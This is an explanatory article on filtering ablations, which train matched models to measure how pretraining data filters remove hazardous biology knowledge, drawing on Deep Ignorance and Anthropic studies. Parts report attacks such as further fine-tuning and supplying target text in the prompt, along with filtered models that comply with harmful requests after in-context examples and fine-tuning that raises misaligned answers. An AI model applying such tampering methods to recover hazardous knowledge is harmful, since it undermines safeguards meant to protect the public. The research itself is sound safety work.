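# How to test pretraining data filters with matched models, and what small-model results say about frontier systems

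## What a filtering ablation is and why frontier models are rarely tested this way

A filtering ablation is an experiment that measures what a data filter does to a language model. Researchers train two or more models by the same recipe, leave certain text out of the training data for one of them, and compare the results. The omitted text is usually material that a developer regards as hazardous, such as laboratory methods for making a virus spread more easily. The word "ablation" comes from medicine, where it means removing tissue, and experimenters now use it for any test that removes one part of a system to learn what that part was doing.

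Developers filter pretraining data because knowledge is hard to remove from a model once the model has learned it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, started from the idea that an attacker will find it much harder to get dangerous help from a model that never learned the material. It takes experiments to find out whether a given filter achieves that and what else the model fails to learn as a result.

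### Pretraining, loss and compute

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most other methods in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence this process produces. A model also gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, so a developer who wants a model not to know something starts with the pretraining data.

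The usual score for pretraining is the loss, the model's average prediction error on held-out text, which is text kept out of training. The error on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports a loss of about 10.8 for random guessing among roughly 50,000 possible tokens, and 3.37 for a billion-parameter model trained on a small sample of raw web text. A loss of 3.37 equals the loss from guessing among about 29 equally likely tokens, and researchers call that number (e to the power 3.37) the perplexity.

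A loss figure is meaningful only if you know which text it was measured on. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, all measured on one fixed dataset from its own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The same models would have had different losses on virology papers. This is useful in a filtering ablation because the experimenter can measure loss on the hazardous subject separately from loss on everything else.

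Many developers end pretraining with annealing, also called midtraining, a short stage on selected, higher-quality data. O'Brien and colleagues used 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of annealing data with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. If a filter covered only the first stage, the model could still learn from specialist text in the second. Further stages follow pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training program rewards good results. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. An experimenter can therefore compare two models before either is trained as an assistant.

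Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, so 4 more. Mohri and colleagues call the rule standard and credit it to a 2020 paper that Kaplan led. It leaves out some work, such as the part that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once, but it is close enough for comparing runs that differ by factors of hundreds.

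### What a filter does and how it goes wrong

A document filter is a program that keeps or drops each document in the training corpus. The kind that takes the least compute looks for words on a list. Another kind takes more compute because it uses a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that a document belongs to the hazardous subject, and drops every document above some threshold. Developers can chain the two, so that the classifier runs only on documents the word list has flagged.

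Any such filter misses some hazardous documents and removes some harmless ones. Lowering the classifier's threshold reduces the misses but removes more harmless documents. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward removing too much.

Even at a low rate, the second error can remove far more harmless documents than hazardous ones, because hazardous text is rare. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, of which 100,000 are hazardous. A filter that catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones removes 95,000 hazardous documents and about 2 million harmless ones. More than 95% of what it removes is harmless, and 5,000 hazardous documents remain in the corpus. The wrongly removed documents tend to resemble the hazardous ones, such as vaccine research or a textbook chapter on viral genetics.

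We can't predict what a model will know from these error counts. It might learn the subject from the five thousand missed documents, or learn almost nothing from them. It might also piece together some of the hazardous material from permitted biology. The two million lost documents might have repeated material that the remaining corpus covers. The only way to find out is to train a model on the remaining data and test it.

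The "unfiltered" condition in these experiments omits only the hazard filter, since developers filter web text for quality before they consider hazards. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, drew their web text from DCLM, a public dataset built from the web archive Common Crawl. According to Mohri and colleagues, DCLM's standard version keeps only about 1% of that archive. The experiment therefore measures what the hazard filter adds to the earlier cleaning.

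### Why the test needs a second model

Every filtering study wants two quantities. One is the fall in target knowledge, the knowledge that the filter should keep out. The other is the collateral cost, the loss of retained knowledge, which covers everything the model should still learn, including harmless subjects close to the target. If T is a model's score on target knowledge and R its score on retained knowledge, then

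fall in target knowledge = T(unfiltered) − T(filtered)

collateral cost = R(unfiltered) − R(filtered)

Neither number is worth much alone. Deleting the whole corpus would do wonders for the first, and deleting nothing would make the second zero.

Measuring a filter's effect takes two scores, one from a model trained with the filter and one from a model trained without it. Suppose a developer filters its data, trains a model and finds that it answers 35% of questions on a virology test correctly. Without the filter, the same model might have scored 60%, or it might have scored 36% because it was too small to learn the subject anyway. To find out, the developer can train a second model with the same number of parameters, the same training settings and the same number of tokens, and change only the filter. The match is still imperfect, because filtering removes tokens and the experimenter has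 to decide what to replace them with.

Comparing existing models is a poor substitute for training a matched twin, because existing models can differ in more than the filter. For example, OpenAI wrote in the model card for an open-weight model that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing filters from its earlier GPT-4o (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). Someone could test that model against an open model from a developer that reports no such filter. If OpenAI's model did worse on hazardous biology, the filter might be the reason, but so might a smaller model, fewer training tokens, a corpus with less science in it, or later training that taught the model to refuse.

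Such differences are large in practice. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used about twelve times as much training compute as GPT-4o, a difference that could easily hide the effect of a filter. Published losses do not help either. According to Kaplan, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of two curves but not their heights. Comparing a new filtered model with the same developer's previous model is somewhat better, but the developer will usually have changed the data, size and training recipe between the two.

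### How far the small models are from the frontier

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained have 6.86 billion parameters, to be more exact than the usual 6.9, and each saw 550 billion tokens. By the rule above, one run took

6 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs.

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, take far more compute to train. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, or 22,000 times the compute of the small run. If a developer used the extra compute to scale model size and data equally, both would grow about 150-fold, to a trillion parameters and about 80 trillion tokens.

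Newer figures for frontier training compute vary. In October 2026, the New York Times put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ operations, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶, some considerably less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That figure includes the stages after pretraining, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, and a commenter there adds that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, had guessed that one of those, Mythos, took about 10²⁷, based on Anthropic's total compute.

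| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Multiple of the small run | Source of the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.86 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²² | 1 | 6 × N × D |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 930 | Epoch AI |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 4,400 | McCandlish, via IT之家 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 22,000 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10²⁷ | nearly 44,000 | New York Times, via Parekh |

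Most of these compute figures are outsiders' estimates. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The totals may also include reinforcement learning, which would make the gap in pretraining compute smaller. These uncertainties are too small to explain a gap of thousands of times. But compute is an imperfect measure of ability. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, so a small model trained with 2026 methods may be closer to the frontier in what it can learn than the compute ratio suggests.

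Epoch AI's median estimate for training Grok 4 is $490 million, with 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Training a matched twin for comparison would cost the same again, and the developer would have little use for it. If the filtered model is the product, the twin is the one trained on the hazardous material, and the company would have to guard it. At the same price per operation, one run of the 6.86-billion-parameter model costs about $22,000, so a modest research budget can pay for several runs. Even at that size, according to Goldman, EleutherAI's director Stella Biderman considers the work too expensive and slow for most academic and nonprofit groups. The price of the final runs excludes staff, failed attempts and testing.

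Cost is only part of the reason frontier models are rarely tested this way. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and a second Grok 4 would have taken about 5% of that. At Grok 4's price per operation, a twin of a model trained with under 10²⁶ FLOPs would cost less than $100 million. A large developer could pay this if it thought the answer important enough, but it would have to give up whatever else it would have trained on the same chips. Secrecy also matters. Companies avoid giving details of pretraining because they have competitors and, Biderman adds, because they worry about copyright. She told Goldman that the large companies could certainly do such work, and "who knows if they do it". So some company may have run a filtering ablation at or near the frontier and kept the result to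 itself.

The public evidence therefore comes from small models, and a filter's effect can reverse as models grow. Mohri and colleagues compared raw web text with the output of five filters and found that the raw text gave the worst models when compute was low but beat every filtered version when there was enough compute. A test of only their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, would have favored four of the five filters over no filtering. Their filters selected text for quality, not safety, and they reused the same small pool of text many times, so the results do not carry over directly to hazard filters.

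## The EleutherAI and UK AI Security Institute study

O'Brien, Casper and their co-authors released *Deep Ignorance* as a preprint in August 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Both versions have the same models and main results. The conference version has a shorter list of limitations and adds an experiment in which the researchers trained models further on some of the removed documents.

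The team wanted to measure the effects of filtering pretraining data, which no AI company had published. Some companies had announced that they filter for safety, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had described its method, how much text it removed or how filtering affected the model's abilities.

### The target knowledge and the training recipe

The target knowledge was biology that borders on weapons work but is harmless in itself. The researchers defined it with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy biology test (WMDP-Bio), a public set of 1,273 four-choice questions written by subject experts. The test comes with 24,453 research papers on the target subjects and 66,360 papers on general biology. The team could use this material to build a filter and publish most of the details without handling dangerous information. As a result, the study measures only how well a filter keeps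 out a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

All the models have the architecture of Pythia 6.9B, an earlier EleutherAI model. The pretraining text came from 410 million English web documents. Half of the annealing text was web text that had not been used earlier in training. The other half was mainly scientific papers (11.5 billion tokens), examples of instructions with answers (8.4 billion), Wikipedia (3.7 billion) and questions and answers from the StackExchange websites (1.4 billion). O'Brien and colleagues included more science than is usual in such mixtures so that the unfiltered model would score well above chance on WMDP-Bio, leaving room for a filter to lower the score.

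A model's parameters start as random numbers, and two runs with different starting numbers produce slightly different models even on the same data. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*, every pretraining run in the study started from the same random numbers, which EleutherAI has released. The runs also used identical training settings, and the filtered models repeated a little of their remaining data to reach the same total of 550 billion tokens. The researchers therefore deliberately varied only the filter. Some chance variation remains, since removing documents probably also changes when the others appear in training.

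One full run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. The compute contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000, so a real project of this kind costs much more than the $22,000 per run implied by Grok 4's price per operation.

### How the filter works

The filter has two stages, a blocklist and a classifier. The blocklist contains 6,178 technical terms. To make it, the researchers had Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B extract specialist terms from 15,231 of the target papers and then judge whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The blocklist stage flags any document that contains two or more of the terms. It flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents.

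The classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small model for analyzing text, which the team trained on about 198,000 labeled documents. Most of the expert-labeled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear online in lecture transcripts or news articles. So the researchers also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added web documents that Llama had labeled.

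The classifier splits each flagged document into chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk contains target knowledge. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the filter removes the document. The team's main threshold was 0.0105, so a flagged document stayed only if the classifier was about 99% sure that each chunk was harmless. This removed 4.96% of the annealing documents, roughly half of what the blocklist alone would have removed. A more lenient version with a threshold of 0.5 removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents. Building and running the filter added less than 1% to the compute for training a model.

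In a test on labeled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of those with target knowledge, but it also flagged a lot of harmless text. The researchers had Llama label about 75,000 flagged web documents, and by their counts it put about 8,500 of them, or 11%, in the target category. If those documents were typical, roughly nine in ten of the web documents the blocklist removed were off target. The target documents would then make up about 1% of the pretraining corpus, close to the share the lenient classifier removed.

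At the main threshold, the classifier also mistakenly removed annealing documents such as a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's accuracy on the full training data because labeling enough of it would have been too much work, but they think the filters probably removed a lot of harmless text.

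### The arms and the released models

Training had two stages, pretraining and annealing, so the team could use a different filter in each. They trained one unfiltered model and five filtered ones. The paper's "Strong Filter" model used the blocklist alone in both stages. Its "Weak Filter" model used the blocklist alone in pretraining and the blocklist plus classifier in annealing. The released model called "e2e-weak-filter" (for "end-to-end") is different from the paper's Weak Filter model because it used the blocklist plus classifier in both stages.

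EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page for the unfiltered model, lists 18 models in the release. Six are the study's arms, four are from the end of pretraining, before annealing, and eight had further treatment. Four pretraining runs for six arms suggests that some arms shared a run and split only at annealing. Sharing a run allows more comparisons for little extra compute, since annealing takes a tenth as many tokens as pretraining.

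EleutherAI also released copies of the models saved during training, 101 from each pretraining run and 11 from each annealing run. Other researchers can use them to see when a filtered model falls behind the unfiltered one, without repeating the pretraining. The team withheld the filtered-out documents as a precaution.

### What filtering did to the scores

The team tested target knowledge in two formats, each with only the WMDP-Bio questions that suited it. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt included the question and all four answers. In the cloze format, the prompt included only the question, and the researchers counted the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. Guessing scores about 25% in either format.

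The researchers used four standard tests of retained knowledge and general ability. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics. PIQA has questions about everyday physical situations. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description, and in LAMBADA it predicts the last word of a passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for every filter combination.

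| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist + classifier | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 |
| Blocklist + classifier | Blocklist + classifier | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 |
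| Blocklist + classifier | Blocklist | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 |
| Blocklist + lenient classifier | Blocklist + lenient classifier | 38.02 | 29.37 | 44.13 | 77.04 | 46.85 | 55.29 |

Every filter lowered both WMDP-Bio scores. With the blocklist in both stages, the cloze score fell by 11.9 percentage points, to the level of guessing. The multiple-choice score fell by 7.6 points, only about 40% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues write that their best filters brought WMDP-Bio down to "near-random chance", which fits the cloze scores but not the multiple-choice scores of 34% or 35%, since guessing on a four-choice test would give 25%.

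Scores on the two formats may differ because a model that sees all four answers can rule some out by comparing them, without knowing the subject. The researchers also considered whether the filter might have removed so many exam-style documents that the filtered model was worse at multiple-choice tests on any subject. To check, they trained the unfiltered model and the paper's Weak Filter model on about 99,000 additional multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both models gained about 2 points on WMDP-Bio and the gap between them stayed at almost 10 points, which makes unfamiliarity with the format a poor explanation for the gap.

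The lenient classifier removed about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the blocklist, yet it produced 65% of the blocklist's fall in the multiple-choice score and 59% of its fall in the cloze score. This would make sense if most of the documents the blocklist removed didn't contain the target material. The harsher filters lowered both scores further, which suggests that the target text the lenient classifier left in still taught the model something.

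General scores barely changed, except on LAMBADA. MMLU fell by 1.7 points with the blocklist in both stages and by 0.1 with the paper's Weak Filter. The two largest MMLU falls were in the two arms that used the blocklist alone in annealing, the stage with most of the scientific papers. MMLU includes virology, so part of a fall could be the loss the filter is meant to cause. The researchers therefore scored biology separately from the other subjects, and they claimed only "no apparent net degradation of non-bio capabilities". This claim doesn't rule out a loss of harmless biology knowledge, which is the knowledge most at risk from a filter like this one.

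The paper's Weak Filter model averages 57.9% over the four general tests, against 56.1% for the unfiltered model. Nearly all of the difference comes from LAMBADA, so I would not read it as evidence that filtering improves a model. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score dropped from 63% to 47% during annealing. The blocklist model was about 2 points behind the unfiltered one on that test at the end of pretraining, but it then lost less in annealing.

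Differences of a percentage point or two may be due to chance, since the release has only one run of each filter combination. Even the same model's score varies slightly between the paper's tables. The model with the blocklist in both stages scores 35.37% on the multiple-choice questions in one table and 34.68% in another.

### Further training on the target subject

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and train it further. The researchers therefore trained the models on the WMDP target papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. All the models improved on WMDP-Bio, but the filtered ones still ended with noticeably lower scores than the unfiltered one.

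For comparison, the team used circuit breaking, which developers apply after pretraining to scramble a model's internal activity when it processes text on the target subject. The unfiltered model with circuit breaking scored 29.49% on the multiple-choice questions, lower than any of the models that had only a filter. But a small amount of further training brought its score back to the level of the untreated model. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the effect, whereas the filtered models learned nothing about the target from Wikipedia. A low score can therefore mean either that a model never learned the subject or that its knowledge is being suppressed, and further training is one way to find out which.

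O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards. They call a model tamper-resistant if its WMDP-Bio score stays below the unfiltered model's after the further training, and they do not expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good data. Three hundred million tokens is still a small amount, about 0.06% of the models' pretraining data, and someone who can train for a hundred steps can probably train for thousands. The researchers think getting suitable text would be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though they cover comparatively harmless material.

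The result sets a lower limit on how much further training on target text a filtered model needs to catch up. The 6.9-billion-parameter models had not caught up after 300 million tokens of these papers, and the experiment stopped there. The researchers also point out that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist.

The experiment added for ICLR replaced the WMDP papers with the 80,000 removed annealing documents that the classifier had rated most likely to contain target knowledge. Per token, these documents raised WMDP-Bio scores less than the papers did, especially in the cloze version. This is unsurprising, because the question writers had drawn on those papers. The researchers add that the difference would probably shrink if an attacker had everything that the filter removed.

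### Where filtering did not help

The filtered models lacked the target information but could still use it when it was in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of target papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the right abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

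This is a serious gap if a model has a search tool, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same tool could find the information without the model. They also suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could use this gap to connect the model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the text.

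Besides filtering, the team tried to teach the model false biology. They had Claude rewrite the target papers with errors, subtle in one version and absurd in another, and mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing data. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised WMDP-Bio scores. Since false statements should not teach correct facts, the researchers suspect that the documents made the model better at guessing among biology-sounding answers. If they are right, a filtered model's score can rise without any gain in target knowledge.

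Filtering may also work only for some kinds of behavior. Two other groups had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of their training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues tested a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models from one of those groups. The filtered model resisted further training only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was more likely to comply with a harmful request after seeing examples of compliance in the prompt.

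They suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small part of its training data, but not against tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which need no special facts. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of experiments differed in more than the type of text. The researchers also warn against assuming that results from models this small apply to large ones.

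### The limits the researchers name

The filtering results come from a single model size. The models handle only text and had no instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. According to EleutherAI, they often repeat themselves and do not follow instructions. The team skipped instruction tuning because it tested the models with question-answering tests. These measure factual knowledge related to biological risk, and the study has no direct evidence on whether a model could help someone through a laboratory procedure.

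The models were also weak for their size. To save money for more filtering experiments, the team stopped training at 550 billion tokens, when the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. Its final score was 52.8%, compared with 46% for always choosing the longest answer. On the harder multiple-choice subset in the table, the unfiltered model scored about 43%, while OLMo-2 7B scored 58% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 65%. Both are open models of about the same size, trained on far more text.

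The unfiltered model had learned only part of the target subject, so the filter had only that part to prevent. With more training, a filtered model might learn more from the target documents that the filter missed. Those documents could equally contain too little to matter, in which case a better unfiltered model would make the filter's effect look larger. The study tested only one model size and one length of training, so it can't show which would happen with a stronger model.

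O'Brien and colleagues list studying larger and more capable models as future work. They write that "establishing scaling trends for data filtering" could help developers estimate how well filtering works as models improve.

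## Choosing which models to train and what each comparison shows

The difference between an unfiltered model and a matched filtered model is the total effect of the filtering policy. Filtering both reduces the amount of training text and removes particular content. Either change can make the model worse, so a third model is needed to separate their effects.

### Splitting a filter's effect in two

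The third model is the random-removal control. The experimenter deletes as many tokens as the filter did but picks the documents at random. If U, R and F are the scores of the unfiltered, random-removal and filtered models on one test, then

U − F = (U − R) + (R − F)

U − R is the effect of losing that much text, regardless of its content. R − F is the effect of losing the text the filter chose rather than an average sample. The equation holds for any three numbers, but separating the two effects is useful because they call for different remedies.

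Suppose a filter removes 10% of a corpus and the developer trains on the rest without replacing anything. The scores below are invented.

| Test (invented scores, % correct) | U | R | F | Total fall (U − F) | From losing text (U − R) | From losing this content (R − F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target subject | 60 | 59 | 42 | 18 | 1 | 17 |
| Harmless biology | 70 | 68 | 63 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Other subjects | 65 | 63 | 64 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

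Nearly all of the fall in target knowledge comes from the content of the removed text, as the developer intended. Of the 7 points lost in harmless biology, the developer could probably recover 2 by adding ordinary text. The other 5 were lost because of what the filter removed, so recovering them would require a more accurate filter or replacement text on the same harmless subjects. On other subjects, the filtered model scores higher than the random-removal model because the filter removed text that taught little about them. A developer who had only U and F would have wrongly attributed the filtered model's 1-point loss on those subjects to the filter's choices.

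How much the random-removal control adds depends on how the developer handles the missing text. If the developer replaces it with fresh text from the same source, the control trains on another sample of the same corpus, so it amounts to a second unfiltered run. If the developer repeats old text or trains for fewer steps, the control shows how much that harms the model.

### Random removal in practice

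Researchers who filter for quality often use randomly chosen text as a baseline. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares 1.34-billion-parameter models trained on either the 20% of a corpus selected by a filter or a random 20%. Training on the filter's selection raised scores on a group of standard question-answering tests by 4.13 percentage points compared with the random 20%. *TBDFiltering* (2026) also uses uniformly random text as its baseline. Safety studies use this control less often. O'Brien and colleagues did not include it, and neither did *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which filtered medical text as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

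One safety study shows how much the control can matter, although it filtered fine-tuning data, the small set of examples used to adapt a finished model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an AI system remove 244 of 1,000 chat examples that seemed likely to cause misbehavior. They then measured how much fine-tuning raised the rate at which a model chose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. Their first control dropped 500 random examples, about twice as many as the filter, so they added one that dropped 244.

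On GPT-4.1, fine-tuning raised the rate by 1.28 percentage points without the filter, 1.17 with it and 0.73 when 244 random examples were removed instead, so the filter did worse than random removal. On the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the rise was 2.05 points without the filter, 0.92 with it and 4.08 with random removal. The content effect was almost three times the total effect because removing examples at random made the rise larger. The filter also beat random removal on a third model, and on a fourth every rise was too small to compare. Most of these differences are tiny, and the researchers regard shifts of about half a point as too small to matter. Removing a quarter of a thousand-example dataset is also a harsher change than removing 5% of a pretraining corpus. Still, random removal reduced the rise on GPT-4.1 more than the filter did, and comparing only the filtered and unfiltered models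 would have missed this and suggested that the filter was beneficial.

A random control should remove the same number of tokens as the filter, not the same number of documents, because technical documents tend to be long. It may also need to remove similar types of text. A biology filter removes many scientific papers, while a plain random control removes mostly ordinary web pages, so R − F would include the effect of losing scientific writing in general.

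*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of how to tell which documents a model has seen, describes a matching method that would suit a filtering test. The researchers grouped documents by source and length, sorted them by how hard an earlier version of the model found them to predict, and paired neighbors. They then flipped a coin to choose which document in each pair went into training. In a filtering ablation, the experimenter would pair each document the filter removed with a similar one it kept, and delete the partners in the control arm.

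### Testing several filter strengths

A single filtered model shows the effect of one filter setting. Training several models with progressively stricter filters produces a dose-response curve, as in drug testing. The curve shows whether a stricter setting would remove more of the target knowledge and at what point the damage to other capabilities starts to increase.

Comparing two kinds of filter also requires testing each at several settings and plotting the results as a curve, because at a single setting one filter may look better only because it is stricter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared a filter that drops whole documents with one that drops individual tokens. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighboring subject. They varied both filters to remove between 3% and 50% of the training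 tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. For the same loss on medical text, the token filter gave a lower loss on biology, so its advantage did not depend on the choice of a single threshold.

Glarou and Jaggi used less compute to make a fair comparison. Their method adds training steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text. They compared it with a token filter, choosing the filter's removal rate so that both methods produced about the same general loss on their smallest model. This matches the damage to general performance at one point, but it doesn't show which method works better when that damage is larger or smaller.

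The filter settings on a curve need not be evenly spaced. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English and Spanish stories and treated Spanish as the material to remove. Filtering lost much of its effect once the filter missed even a little Spanish. If the same is true of hazardous text, the settings closest to complete removal are the most informative.

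They also built a curve by training models on all the harmless text plus increasing amounts of Spanish. Because they knew how much Spanish each of these models had seen, they could use the curve to convert any other model's loss into an equivalent number of Spanish tokens. For example, one model had seen 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens while training with a method meant to confine Spanish to a removable part of the network. After they removed that part, the model's loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on just 965,000 Spanish tokens. Adding Spanish this way keeps the harmless text constant, whereas making a filter stricter changes it. But it requires knowing which text belongs to the target category, which is much easier for Spanish than for hazardous biology.

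Adding documents can extend a curve past the natural amount of target text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when asked to act as one. The 6.9-billion-parameter models chose the misaligned answer 31% of the time after filtering, 45% with the natural amount of such text and 51% with extra synthetic documents about misbehaving AI. On questions that the synthetic documents did not cover, the figures were 22%, 40% and 40%. The three conditions differ in the kind of text as well as the amount, because the filter removed most discussion of AI, good and bad, while the added documents were all about bad behavior.

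### Anthropic's paired runs

In August 2025, the same month O'Brien and colleagues wrote that no AI company had published such results, Anthropic published an experiment with a range of filter strengths. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of examples. They describe the model size only as "medium".

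The team first compared six ways to detect hazardous documents:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labeled examples
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with written rules about what counts as hazardous
- a model fine-tuned on hazardous text, which flags documents that it predicts much better than an ordinary model does
- the same method with a model that sees hazardous examples in its prompt instead
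- fastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at words and pairs of words
- a search for names from a list of hazardous items

The researchers had no labeled documents to test these methods on, so they made some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version that doesn't refuse answered questions from WMDP, the larger test that includes WMDP-Bio. They scored every method except the name search by F1, which combines the share of hazardous documents a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Prompted Claude scored 0.96 and the fine-tuned small model scored 0.94.

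Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model to scan it. They tried the small model alone, in parallel with the name search, and followed by prompted Claude as a second step. Adding the name search gave no consistent benefit. The model trained on data from the two-step filter, which included the classifier with the best F1 score, had a slightly higher hazard score than the unfiltered model.

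Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. This is plausible, because a direct answer to a test question is easier to recognize than a few hazardous paragraphs in a long web page. The second step would also have weakened the filter if it mainly cleared documents that the first had flagged. Neither explanation accounts for the filtered model scoring higher than the unfiltered one, though that difference may be chance. The F1 ranking didn't predict which filter would work, so a developer has to judge a filter by the models trained on its output.

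The team went on with the small classifier alone and varied its threshold. They measured target knowledge with WMDP questions and retained knowledge with tests of prose, computer code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. For multiple-choice tests, they reported each filtered model's score relative to chance:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

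A relative score of 1 means the filter changed nothing, and 0 means it reduced the model to guessing. For prose and code, the score was 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the unfiltered model's, which also equals 1 when nothing changes.

At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). Accuracy above the 25% chance level therefore fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, a relative score of about 0.67, which Anthropic reports as a 33% reduction. The harmless tests showed no significant drop at this threshold. Across all thresholds, the filter did not seem to hurt four of the five harmless tests. Results on the fifth, mathematics, were noisy, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others.

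The 33% figure and the 2.9-point fall describe the same result, and a reader needs both. The relative score is better for comparing tests with different starting points, but it is unstable when the unfiltered model scores barely above chance. If that model had scored 28%, three points above chance, a one-point fall would also have been a 33% reduction. A developer who picks a threshold from such a range should also train a new pair of models at that threshold, because the best of several noisy results is usually due partly to luck.

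### Removing a neighboring subject

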